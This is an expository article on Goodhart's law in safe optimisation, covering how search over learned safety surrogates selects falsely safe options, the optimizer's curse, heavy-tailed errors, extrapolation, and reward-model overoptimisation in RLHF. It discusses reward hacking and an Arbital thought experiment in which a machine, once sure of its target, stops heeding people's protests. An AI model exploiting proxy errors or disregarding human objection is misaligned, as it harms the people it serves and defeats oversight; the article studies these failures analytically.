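# Goodhart's law in safe optimisation: how search exploits errors in learned models of safety

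## Searching for the best option when safety is only estimated

Safe optimisation is the search for the option that scores highest on some objective among those that meet a safety requirement, such as the fastest controller setting that does not damage the machine or the strongest dose that does not harm the patient. Checking the safety of every option is usually too expensive or puts someone at risk. Engineers therefore fit a surrogate, a model learned from data that predicts the quantity they cannot measure everywhere, and run the search on that. The search moves towards options that score well, but an option may score well because it is good or because the surrogate is wrong there, and the score does not show which. A surrogate that is accurate on average can therefore still lead the search to an unsafe option that it rates as safe. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that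 a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once somebody optimises the measure.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) trained simulated robots by trial and error to reach a target, push a box or press a button without hitting obstacles. Each collision added 1 to an episode's cost, and a policy (the rule that chooses a robot's actions from what it senses) counted as safe if its average cost per episode stayed under a limit. Most of the policies trained without access to that cost, using instead a cost model fitted to comparisons between pairs of episodes and to labels that marked episodes as safe or unsafe. A program, rather than human judges, produced these comparisons and labels from the true costs. One baseline, PPO-BT, combined a standard training algorithm with a Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two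 scores into the probability that a judge prefers one item to the other. The limit on the learned cost was zero.

| Task | Limit on true cost | True cost of PPO-BT | Learned cost of PPO-BT (limit 0) | Accuracy of its cost model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 26.97 | 0.12 | 85% |
| Push | 35 | 41.85 | 1.62 | 84% |
| Button | 40 | 50.78 | −0.51 | 82% |

By its own cost model, PPO-BT finished close to the limit on each task. It was under the limit on Button, over it on Goal by less than the variation between runs, and over it by somewhat more on Push. Measured by the number of collisions, it overshot by 20 to 35 per cent. The same algorithm with access to the true costs ended close to the limits (20.70, 36.17 and 38.25), which suggests that errors in the cost model caused the overshoot. On three locomotion tasks with a speed limit, PPO-BT stayed within bounds on Walker2d and overshot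 slightly on the other two.

Li and colleagues attribute the underestimated costs to the shape of the learned cost distribution. A robot that has hit one obstacle is likely to hit more, so a few episodes have very large costs and raise the average. A Bradley–Terry model learns the order of episodes and tends to spread their costs symmetrically, so it loses the long tail and underestimates the average. Their method pushes the learned cost of unsafe episodes further above the limit. It brought the true cost under the limit on all three tasks but reduced performance. On Push, the policy's return fell from 4.09 to 3.20.

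### The problem stated formally

Write x for an option, which may be a design, a dose or a whole policy, and f(x) for the objective. The task is to

maximise f(x) subject to g(x) ≥ 0,

where g(x), the true margin, is how far x lies on the safe side. For the robots, g(x) is the cost limit minus the policy's average cost. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, give a more general version with several safety functions, each of which has to reach its own threshold; g is then the smallest of the margins. They also set safety apart from ordinary feasibility. A design that breaks a feasibility requirement is merely useless, whereas trying out an unsafe one can wreck the equipment or kill someone. Their formulation therefore includes a failure budget, the number of unsafe trials the search may make before it has failed. For crashed simulations the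 budget can be generous. Often it is zero.

The search uses ĝ(x), the surrogate's estimate of the safety margin, in place of the true margin g(x), and in many problems it also has only an estimate of f. The true safe set contains every x with g(x) ≥ 0. The predicted safe set contains every x that the method accepts as safe, which in the simplest case means every x with ĝ(x) ≥ 0. Options in the predicted set but not the true one are falsely safe. The Button policy, for example, had an estimated margin of 0.51 but a true margin of −10.78.

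The opposite mistake, rejecting options that are safe, causes no harm but can ruin performance. RLSF, another baseline in the robot study, overestimated costs so much that on Button its true cost was only 4.26, against a limit of 40, and its return was −2.01, compared with about 9 for the other methods.

Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, also distinguish feasibility under the learned model from what they call ground-truth feasibility. They explain that even small errors matter because optimisers look for extreme points. When safety and performance conflict, the best option usually lies on the edge of the predicted safe set, where ĝ(x) = 0. There, even a slight overestimate of the safety margin makes the chosen option unsafe, whereas an error of the same size deep inside the set would do no harm.

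### Three settings

How much damage a falsely safe option does, and whether anyone notices in time, depends on how the search gets its data.

In offline optimisation, researchers have a fixed dataset and make one decision. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. Researchers fit a neural network, called the surrogate, to designs whose values have already been measured, follow its gradient uphill for a set number of steps, and propose the final design. They use this method for proteins and materials, where each new measurement is expensive. They take no measurements between fitting the surrogate and choosing the design, so they can discover a mistake in the surrogate only when somebody builds the design.

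Tuning a live system works differently, because each trial yields a new measurement. The standard tool is Bayesian optimisation, which refits a surrogate model after every trial and uses it to choose the next one. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) describes the safe version, in which the algorithm identifies the settings it can treat as safe and tries the most useful one. New data can correct the surrogate, but each trial runs on the real system. In the medical applications that *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) discusses, violating a safety constraint means harming a patient.

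The remaining setting is training a policy against a learned score, as in the robot study. Developers of language models do this on a large scale through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Safe RLHF adds a learned cost for harmful answers. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) formulates it, training maximises the average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, subject to the average learned cost staying below a threshold. The reference model supplies the reference distribution, the ordinary behaviour where the search starts and near which the scores are somewhat trustworthy. Training then changes the policy, which changes the kind of answer that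 the reward model scores. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a distribution shift caused by the learned reward itself.

The settings also differ in what "safe" has to mean. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways to write the constraint. One of the most popular formulations limits the expected total cost of an episode. The strictest require the cost to stay under its threshold at every step with probability one. A policy with an average cost of 20 may cost 20 every time, or nothing in nine episodes and 200 in the tenth. Limiting the average may be enough for minor scrapes, but not for the torque on a robot's joint or the size of a single dose, two of the examples in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025). The probability of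 entering an unsafe state at least once in an episode is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so capping that number at 0.01 keeps the chance of any violation to at most 1 per cent, while capping it at 20 doesn't limit the chance at all.

*A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) calls a method "constrained" if only its final answer must be safe, and "safe" if every trial along the way must be safe too, with high probability. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that in RLHF, too, training can converge to a safe policy after running any number of unsafe ones.

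### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in 1975 when he remarked that a pattern found in past data is likely to break down as soon as the authorities try to steer by it. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark, Marilyn Strathern made it popular, and attempts to turn it into mathematics are recent. The classification most useful here comes from Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, who distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its link to the goal:

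- Regressional: choosing the option with the highest proxy value also chooses for a large error in the proxy.
- Extremal: optimisation pushes into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal differs from the one in the data.
- Causal: somebody intervenes to raise the proxy, and the intervention breaks the connection that made the proxy informative.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, manipulates the proxy.

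The first two matter most for a search over a surrogate. Regressional Goodhart corresponds to selection error, the bias that arises because an option chosen for its high score tends to be one whose score is too high. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, identify regressional Goodhart with the optimizer's curse in decision analysis. In the simplest model the proxy is the goal plus random noise, so the effect can occur even when the options are ordinary and the measurement is unbiased. Extremal Goodhart corresponds to extrapolation error, the surrogate's error on options unlike those it was trained on. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance. A model that predicts storm damage from such readings can be wrong in a gale even if it is right on every ordinary day.

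Both errors are gaps between ĝ and g. A wrongly specified goal is a different problem, because g itself leaves something out. If a dosing study defines safety as an absence of liver damage, a surrogate that predicts liver damage perfectly will still classify as safe a drug that harms the heart but not the liver. Because the surrogate's predictions are already perfect, neither more data on liver damage nor more caution about the surrogate's errors will help.

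The robot study shows that a policy can satisfy a learned limit and break the real one, but not how much of the excess came from optimisation pressure. A cost model can misjudge the average even when it ranks and classifies every episode correctly. For example, three episodes with true costs of 0, 10 and 100 have an average of about 37, far above a limit of 20. A model that scores them −2, −1 and 2, where a negative score means safe, ranks and labels all three correctly. But the average score is below zero, so a policy that produces these episodes passes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that perfect ranking and classification may not be enough, because the labels carry no information about how bad an unsafe episode is. On the Goal task, their Bradley–Terry model also put the average on the wrong side of the limit for a fixed sample of 5,000 episodes, which suggests that the search was not the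 only cause of the overshoot.

### Why a good test score is weak evidence

At any option x the surrogate gives one number, but the data usually leave a range of true values possible, and the width of that range is the surrogate's uncertainty at x. Part of it is noise, because repeated measurements of the same setting differ. The rest is ignorance about the function itself, which is typically large where there are few measurements nearby. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) calls these data uncertainty and model uncertainty, and says that in principle more data or better modelling can reduce the latter. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) adds that some model uncertainty remains however much data comes from the usual source, and can be removed only with data from a different source. A search that favours unusual options runs into this kind, since many more measurements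 of ordinary designs may not reduce the uncertainty about the unusual design it is about to recommend. Many surrogates report a figure for their uncertainty, which is also an estimate. A cautious method can subtract a multiple of that figure from ĝ(x) to get a pessimistic bound before it accepts x.

Test error is an average over options drawn from the same source as the training data, while the search returns a single option picked for its score, so test error does not establish whether that option is safe. Suppose ĝ gives the wrong sign for one option in a thousand, and the search covers a million. A thousand options are then misclassified, and the selected option's membership in that group cannot be determined from the error rate.

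*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews problems proven to be easy to learn and easy to optimise, yet impossible to optimise from samples. "Easy to learn" here means that a reasonable number of samples yields, with high probability, a model that is accurate on average or on most inputs. One example is maximum coverage, the task of choosing a limited number of sets that together cover as many items as possible. When the function is known, a simple greedy method always reaches at least 63 per cent of the best value. From samples alone, the best fraction that any algorithm can guarantee shrinks towards zero as the problem grows. For a class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1, no algorithm working from samples can guarantee a result much closer than 1/2 to the minimum. In all the hard cases, the optimum is hidden in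 a small part of the problem's structure that the samples almost never reveal, although they reveal the rest. These are worst cases constructed for the proofs, and they concern the objective rather than a safety constraint. An ordinary engineering surrogate may behave far better, but its test error alone cannot show that it does.

Experiments also suggest that a more accurate model does not always produce a better policy. In the robot study, the safer Button policy had a true cost 13 points lower than PPO-BT's, although its cost model was less accurate (80 per cent against 82). For language models, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models, predicted poorly which reward model would train the better policy, and that the correlation was negative. Accuracy on prompts close to those used in training predicted this substantially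 better.

So it matters a great deal where accuracy is measured. Qian and colleagues prove that for several classes of problem, including convex problems, it is enough for the surrogate to be accurate at the points the optimiser visits. This is a much weaker requirement than accuracy everywhere, but it is hard to meet because the path depends on the surrogate, and nobody knows the path until the surrogate exists and the search has run.

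## Why the chosen option is likelier to be unsafe than a typical one

Decision analysts call selection error the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). A company that picks the project with the highest estimated profit will tend to earn less from it than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased (right on average).

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's simplest example. Three options all have a true value of zero, and their estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who takes that option should expect its true value to fall short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations. The expected shortfall is 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. Real differences between the options reduce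 the effect, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revises the expected shortfall for three options spaced one standard deviation apart from 0.22 to 0.54. At a spacing of three standard deviations it is only 0.07, because the best option then has the highest estimate 98 per cent of the time.

The general proof takes one line. Write f̂ for the estimate of f, a for the option with the highest estimate and b for the option that is truly best. Then

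f̂(a) − f(a) ≥ f̂(a) − f(b) ≥ f̂(b) − f(b).

The first step holds because f(b) is at least f(a), and the second because f̂(a) is at least f̂(b). The last difference averages zero because the estimate of b is unbiased, so the first averages zero or more. The argument does not require the errors to be normal or independent, or the list of options to be finite. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias for continuous decisions.

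People who know about the effect still report biased figures. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found 55 recent papers in one management journal in which researchers fitted a model to data, used it to improve a decision and reported the gain. In 53 of them, the reported gain was a model's estimate, and in 35 the estimate came from the same model used to choose the decision.

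### How the largest error grows

Take K options with independent normal errors of mean zero and standard deviation σ, and let m be the largest error. For any t > 0,

exp(t·E[m]) ≤ E[exp(t·m)] ≤ K·exp(t²σ²/2).

The first inequality is Jensen's, which applies because the exponential curve bends upwards. The second holds because exp(t·m) is one of K positive terms, exp(t × error), so it cannot exceed their sum, and each term averages exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

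E[m] ≤ (log K)/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log K).

For large K, the bound is also close to the actual average of the largest error. The expected number of errors above a level u is roughly K·exp(−u²/2σ²), ignoring a factor that changes slowly. If u is a little below σ√(2 log K), this number grows with K, so some error almost certainly exceeds u. The bound is 2.1σ for ten options, where the actual average is 1.5σ. For a hundred options the two values are 3.0σ and 2.5σ, and for a million they are 5.3σ and 4.9σ.

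So the largest error grows without limit as K increases, but very slowly. Searching a million options instead of a hundred does not quite double it. K counts only options whose errors vary independently. Positively correlated errors generally weaken the effect. For example, two nearly identical controller settings will have nearly identical errors, so together they add little more than one would.

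### Unsafe options that pass by luck

Overestimating a safety margin can lead to an accident. Suppose every attractive option (one with a high f) is unsafe, with g = −1. The surrogate's errors are independent and normal with standard deviation 0.5, and the search accepts an option if ĝ ≥ 0. An unsafe option then passes only if its error is at least +1, or two standard deviations. The probability of this is 2.3 per cent. The chance that at least one of K such options passes is 1 − (1 − 0.023)^K.

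| Attractive options (K) | Expected number that pass | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 0.23 | 21% |
| 30 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 100 | 2.3 | 90% |

We now add 900 duller options to the hundred attractive ones. Each is safe, with g = +1, and has a lower f than any of the attractive ones. The predicted safe set will contain about 880 of the duller options and two or three falsely safe ones. An option drawn at random from this set has about a 1 in 390 chance of being unsafe. But the search takes the accepted option with the highest f, which is unsafe whenever the surrogate accepts even one attractive option. That happens 90 per cent of the time, even though the surrogate classifies almost 98 per cent of the thousand options correctly.

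A falsely safe option in this example has an average estimated margin of about +0.19, which looks like an ordinary narrow pass.

For a fixed number of options, a more accurate surrogate greatly reduces the risk. If the standard deviation of the error falls from 0.5 to 0.25, an unsafe option needs an error of four standard deviations to pass, and the chance that at least one in a hundred passes drops from 90 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The chance returns to 90 per cent with about 73,000 attractive options. A program that scores designs with a neural network can easily compare that many, though an engineer working by hand would struggle to.

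The example is deliberately extreme because every attractive option in it is unsafe. If some attractive options were safe, the search would sometimes choose one of them. But making an option safer often lowers its performance, and then a correct safety check would remove a disproportionate share of the options with the highest f.

### Solutions on the boundary

The chosen option can easily be unsafe even when there are few bad options that might look safe by luck. When safety limits performance, the solution usually has ĝ(x) = 0, so its true margin is minus the surrogate's error at that point. If the error is as likely to be positive as negative, the solution is unsafe half the time, and a more accurate surrogate reduces only the size of the violation. The formulas in *COBALT* (2021), a method for optimising expensive simulations under constraints, imply the same result, since using the mean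 prediction as the constraint amounts to allowing a 50 per cent chance of violation.

In an industrial case, each active constraint failed almost exactly half the time. Sapin, Cousin and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Application of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties*, optimised a pair of Airbus telecommunication satellites that share a launch. They maximised the first satellite's working life in orbit, which depends on how much propellant it has left after climbing from the launcher's orbit. At the optimum of 20.43 years, two constraints were active: the duration of the climb and the load of electric propellant. The team then let 18 quantities vary randomly, including thruster efficiency and the accuracy of the propellant gauge. The two active constraints failed in 50.45 and 50.30 per cent of the simulated cases, and the inactive ones almost never failed. The active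 constraints depend on largely different quantities, so the chance of breaking at least one must be near 75 per cent.

Tightening the two limits by one standard deviation cut the failure rates to about 17 per cent and the satellite's life to 20.08 years. Tightening them by three standard deviations brought the failure rates close to zero and cut the life to 19.41 years. Calculating the failure probabilities at every step of the optimisation gave a life of 20.09 years and failure rates below 0.3 per cent, but each step took about 100 times as long.

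These errors came from physical variation rather than a learned model, and the optimiser fixed the design before they took effect. It could not select among them, so the 50 per cent reflects the boundary effect alone. A learned constraint makes an unsafe choice more likely because its errors already exist when the search begins. Where the surrogate overestimates the margin, the predicted safe set extends past the true boundary, and the extra region offers a higher f than the neighbouring stretches. Suppose a boundary has five equally promising stretches with independent, symmetric errors, and the optimiser chooses the one that extends furthest. That choice is safe only if the surrogate underestimates the margin on all five stretches, so it is unsafe 31 times out of 32.

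Small errors in a model's coefficients can also cause large violations. *DAOpt* (2025) describes a test in which Ben-Tal and Nemirovski perturbed the coefficients of one constraint in a standard problem, PILOT4, by at most 0.1 per cent. The solution that was optimal for the original coefficients then violated the constraint by an average of 125 per cent of its limit, and by 450 per cent in the worst case. Such small errors can cause violations this large only if the constraint's terms nearly cancel and their absolute values sum to thousands of times the limit.

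### How the tails of the error decide the outcome

The chosen option is overestimated, but it might still be good. Whether harder optimisation eventually makes the choice worse depends mostly on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse a measure M that equals a goal G plus an error. They keep only the options with the highest M and ask what happens to G as that group shrinks. They call Goodhart's law weak if M and G become uncorrelated within the group, so that further optimisation is useless, and strong if the correlation turns negative. Most of their theorems assume that the error is independent of G. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops that assumption and redefines "weak" to mean that G stays below its maximum and "strong" to mean that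 G falls to its minimum. It adds "benign" for cases in which G goes to its maximum although the correlation vanishes.

| Goal G | Error | What happens as selection on M gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential, independent | G stalls below its maximum; correlation reaches zero |
| Normal | Normal, independent | G keeps rising; correlation falls to zero very slowly |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law, independent | G rises, then falls back to the average of unselected options |
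| Power law | Lighter power law, independent | M becomes an excellent guide to G; correlation approaches 1 |
| Power law | Much heavier power law, independent | Correlation turns negative |
| Never above 0, exponential downwards | Power law, heavier where G is worse | G falls without limit |
| Normal | Normal, correlated with G, smaller variance than G | G keeps rising; correlation falls to zero |
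| Exponential | Power law, largest where G is smallest | G falls to its minimum |

The first six rows come from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who require power laws with finite variance, and the last two from the later paper.

The exponential and power-law rows differ because of how far an error is expected to exceed a level once it has passed it. For an exponential error, this expected excess is the same at every level, while for a power-law error it grows in proportion to the level. An option with a low G needs a larger error to reach the top group. Under a power law, it therefore also tends to pass the threshold by more when it does reach the group, so the very highest scores go to options with low G.

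In the sixth row, the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of G, so checking the surrogate's bias and average squared error would reveal no problem at any quality level. Only the shape of the tail differs, but selection still drives G down without limit.

The condition in the seventh row also matters. For normal variables, the expected goal at a given level of M is proportional to Var(G) + Cov(G, error). This sum is always positive if the error varies less than the goal. If the error varies more and is strongly negatively correlated with the goal, the sum can be negative. The expected goal then falls as M rises, even though both have light tails.

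A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, which proves a similar result for independent errors, called the assumption of independence implausible, because people usually worry about Goodhart's law where a measure behaves differently in different domains. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own simulation uses such a measure. A program recommends content to a user whose taste drifts towards whatever the program has shown before, and the measure underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measured score had a true score of 986, while the best true score available was 56,539.

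For a safety constraint, the tail also determines how unsafe the falsely safe options are. Make the attractive options in the running example much worse, with g = −3, and keep the standard deviation of the error at 0.5. With normal errors the chance that any of a thousand options passes is about one in a million. Now let the errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails, scaled to the same standard deviation. The chance becomes 61 per cent. At the original margin of −1 the two distributions give almost the same pass rate, 2.3 and 2.0 per cent, so tests on mildly unsafe options would hardly tell them apart. (Heavy tails cause similar trouble when training penalises drift from a reference model, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show.)

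### Goodhart's Curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law into an argument about machines that optimise an imperfect statement of what people want. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* sets it out on a website of explanatory articles. Its premises are roughly these:

1. The designers want V, but the machine optimises a proxy U. Even if U is right on average, in some places it is higher than V.
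2. Choosing the option with the highest U selects for those places, especially where U is a noisy estimate of V.
3. A more powerful optimiser searches more options, so it reaches flaws that a weaker one would never have come across.
4. Any correction for these errors is part of what the machine optimises, so the search selects for flaws in the correction as well.

It follows, on this argument, that mistakes too small to notice in ordinary use can dominate the result under strong optimisation.

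The second premise is the optimizer's curse with unequal errors. In Arbital's example, a machine chooses among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the machine can estimate their value to within about $2. The other five lose $20 each, and its estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate belongs to one of the bad actions about nine times in ten.

How much a larger search increases the worst error depends on the tails of the error distribution. With normal errors, a far larger search makes the worst error only modestly larger, so a precise surrogate can remain reliable even as the search grows considerably. With heavy tails, the worst error grows much faster, and even a precise surrogate can't remain reliable for long.

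The weakest step in the argument is the inference that an overestimated option is a bad one. Arbital concedes that nobody has yet convincingly written out the exact conditions under which this holds, and credits Scott Garrabrant with a counterexample. If V and U are jointly normal and positively correlated, the option with the highest U will have a lower V than its score suggests, but picking it is still the best strategy and will probably yield a very high V. This is a fair objection to the argument about objectives, but it is much less reassuring about constraints. In the running example, all the errors are normal and the search still returns an unsafe option 90 per cent of the time, because an option breaks a limit if its safety is overestimated by even slightly more than its apparent margin.

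The fourth premise challenges an obvious remedy, which is to have the machine treat U as an uncertain estimate and avoid options where the uncertainty is large. Arbital distinguishes two gaps. The designers write down a formal target T, which they hope captures V, and U is the machine's current estimate of T. More data closes the gap between U and T but leaves the gap between T and V unchanged. Suppose T defines human values by some property of human brains. A machine that knows little about brains is unsure of T, so it takes people's protests as evidence about T and holds back. Later it scans a brain, learns T precisely and concludes that T is highest when it gives people heroin. Protests now tell it nothing new about T, so they no longer hold it back. The gap between T and V is a misspecified goal, as in the dosing study that counted only liver damage.

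### Does Bayesian shrinkage remove the bias?

Smith and Winkler proposed a remedy. Before looking at the estimates, the analyst states a prior, a distribution for how good options of this kind tend to be, and an error model, which says how far estimates stray from the truth. Bayes' rule combines these with the estimates, and the analyst ranks the options by their posterior means, the expected true values given all the data. With a normal prior and normal errors,

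posterior mean = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the prior and σ is the standard deviation of the error. The noisier the estimate, the more the formula shrinks it towards the prior mean.

Replacing each estimate with its posterior mean removes the bias completely if the prior and the error model are right. Each posterior mean is already the expected true value given all the estimates, and the choice depends only on those estimates, so learning which option ranked highest adds no information. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear in practice where the distributions would come from.

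In the running example, the attractive options all still have g = −1 with an error of 0.5, but the search now accepts any option whose posterior mean is zero or more.

| Prior for the margin | Accepted if ĝ is at least | One attractive option passes | At least one of 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.3% | 90% |
| Mean −1, s.d. 0.5 | 1 | 0.003% | 0.3% |
| The same, but with σ wrongly set to 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.6% | 46% |
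| Mean 0, s.d. 0.5 | 0 | 2.3% | 90% |
| Mean 0.8, s.d. 0.6 | −0.56 | 19% | over 99.99% |

A prior centred on the right value almost eliminates the problem, but halving the assumed error brings much of it back. A prior centred on zero does not help, because it shrinks every margin without changing its sign.

The mistake in the last row is easy to make. An analyst can estimate a prior from the options themselves, using a hierarchical model that estimates how their true values are spread. Smith and Winkler's analysis was hierarchical, as was a similar one published a year later, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by one of the later paper's authors. If the analyst fits such a model to the hundred attractive options alone, it will place them all near −1 and they will be rejected. But if the analyst pools them with the 900 safe ones and fits a single normal prior, its mean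 is 0.8 and its standard deviation 0.6. Shrinkage then pulls the estimates for the unsafe options towards the safe majority, and about 19 of the hundred pass instead of two or three.

Even with a perfect prior, an option whose posterior is normal and centred on zero, the safety boundary, is unsafe with probability one half. To reduce that risk, the search has to accept only options whose posterior mean is some distance above zero.

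Bastani and colleagues give an example in which shrinkage creates the bias. An agency assigns refugees to city A or city B, and its past records come almost entirely from B. A refugee's outcome depends on one characteristic, x, which averages zero, and each unit of x adds one unit to the outcome in either city. The model allows the effect of x to differ between the cities. The records show clearly that the slope of x is 1 in B, but they contain hardly any evidence about its slope in A. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero, splits the effect evenly between a part common to both cities and a part specific to B, so the estimated slope in A is one half. The model therefore predicts that refugees with negative x will do better in A, and the policy sends them there. The predicted gain averages about 0.2 per refugee, but the true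 gain is zero. The model predicts the past records very well, and one trained on fresh records of the same kind would make the same mistake.

This prior treats a world in which x matters equally everywhere as no more likely than one in which it matters only in B. Moving those refugees to A would help twice as much as the model predicts in the second world and not at all in the first, so the prediction is right on average over the two. But if cities rarely differ in this way, most agencies are in the first world, and the model will predict gains for them that do not exist.

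To see how large such a bias might be, Bastani and colleagues built a simulation with 43 cities and realistic refugee characteristics. They generated employment outcomes so that no assignment could beat a random one. When they used the standard method, which predicts employment with a model and then assigns refugees to maximise the prediction, the estimated gain was still around 60 per cent. Published estimates for real refugee programmes, from the same kind of evaluation, range from 22 to 75 per cent. Those estimates could therefore have looked much the same if there had been no gain. This doesn't show that the real gains are illusory, and one of the teams behind the estimates has since produced evidence of gains without relying on a model's predictions.

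## How search leaves the data the model was trained on

The refugee policy sent people to a city that the past records hardly covered, and the model's predictions were wrong there. This is extrapolation error, which can occur without any noise or bad luck. Suppose a delivery robot has one metre in which to stop, and it needs x²/4 metres to stop from a speed of x metres per second. Its true margin is g(x) = 1 − x²/4, so it is safe up to 2 metres per second. An engineer measures the margin perfectly at many speeds between 0 and 1 and fits a straight line, ĝ(x) = 1.04 − 0.25x. The line is never wrong by more than about 4 centimetres within that range. But a search for the highest speed with no negative predicted margin chooses about 4.2 metres per second, where the line reaches zero. The robot needs 4.3 metres to stop from that speed.

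Selection error grows very slowly as the search widens, at least when the errors are normally distributed. In this example, the line's error grows roughly with the square of the speed, so it gets worse as the search moves further from the data. More measurements between 0 and 1 would leave the line almost unchanged, and it would still look accurate when tested on new speeds from that range.

Neural networks make this harder to foresee, because they have many inputs and their errors follow no simple curve. The usual search follows the surrogate's gradient uphill from a measured design:

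x(t+1) = x(t) + η∇f̂(x(t)),

where η sets the size of the step. Attackers use almost the same procedure to make adversarial examples, inputs altered so that a network badly misjudges them. Yu, Ahn and colleagues (2021), in *RoMA*, warn that a designer who follows the gradient may produce such inputs unintentionally, because a network's output can change sharply between neighbouring inputs. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, point out that workable designs often form a thin sheet in a space of many dimensions. The data hardly constrain the network's slope in directions that lead off the sheet, so any overestimate there draws the search away from designs that work.

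One benchmark task is to choose 60 numbers that describe the body of a four-legged robot. Scores run from 0 for the worst known design to 1 for the best, and the best design in the training data scores 0.565. Qian and colleagues used plain gradient ascent to propose 128 new designs in each of eight runs, and the best design from each run scored 0.273 on average.

### Where the surrogate has to be accurate

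Average accuracy is not enough, so Qian and colleagues require that, with high probability, the surrogate's value is within a fraction β of the true value at every point the optimiser evaluates while running on the surrogate. This includes points the optimiser rejects, since an underestimate could make it reject a good option.

One of their theorems covers a greedy algorithm that picks k items one at a time, where extra items never hurt but bring diminishing returns. Their formula gives these guarantees, as a share of the best possible value:

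| Largest error on the path (β) | 10 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 63% |
| 1% | 59% | 31% |
| 10% | 30% | 4% |

These are worst cases, but they show how small errors can add up over a long search.

An optimiser that follows gradients needs accurate slopes instead. For minimising a convex (bowl-shaped) function, Qian and colleagues prove that the result exceeds the true minimum by at most

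(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD,

where T is the number of steps, D the width of the search region, G the steepest true slope and ζ the largest error in the surrogate's gradient along the path. For a convex function, the gap between the current point and the minimum is at most the slope multiplied by the distance still to go. That distance never exceeds D, so a slope error of ζ adds at most ζD. More steps shrink the first term and leave the second alone. A longer search therefore does no harm as long as the gradient stays accurate, but it also visits more points where the gradient has to be accurate.

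Accurate slopes are not enough for a safety constraint. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a surrogate that adds the same constant to every score still ranks the options correctly, so the error is harmless. But if ĝ overestimates every safety margin by 0.1, its slopes are exactly right, yet every solution on its boundary is unsafe by 0.1.

Qian and colleagues say their accuracy condition motivates their practical method but does not guarantee that it works. The method links measured designs into artificial paths of improvement and trains a generative model on those paths. It had the best average rank among 25 methods on five design tasks.

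### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as optimisation against a surrogate gets stronger. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they treated the scores of a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of these labels to serve as surrogates. They then optimised a language model against each small model and scored the results with the large one.

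They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured the strength of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the divergence, these curves fitted the true reward:

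- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

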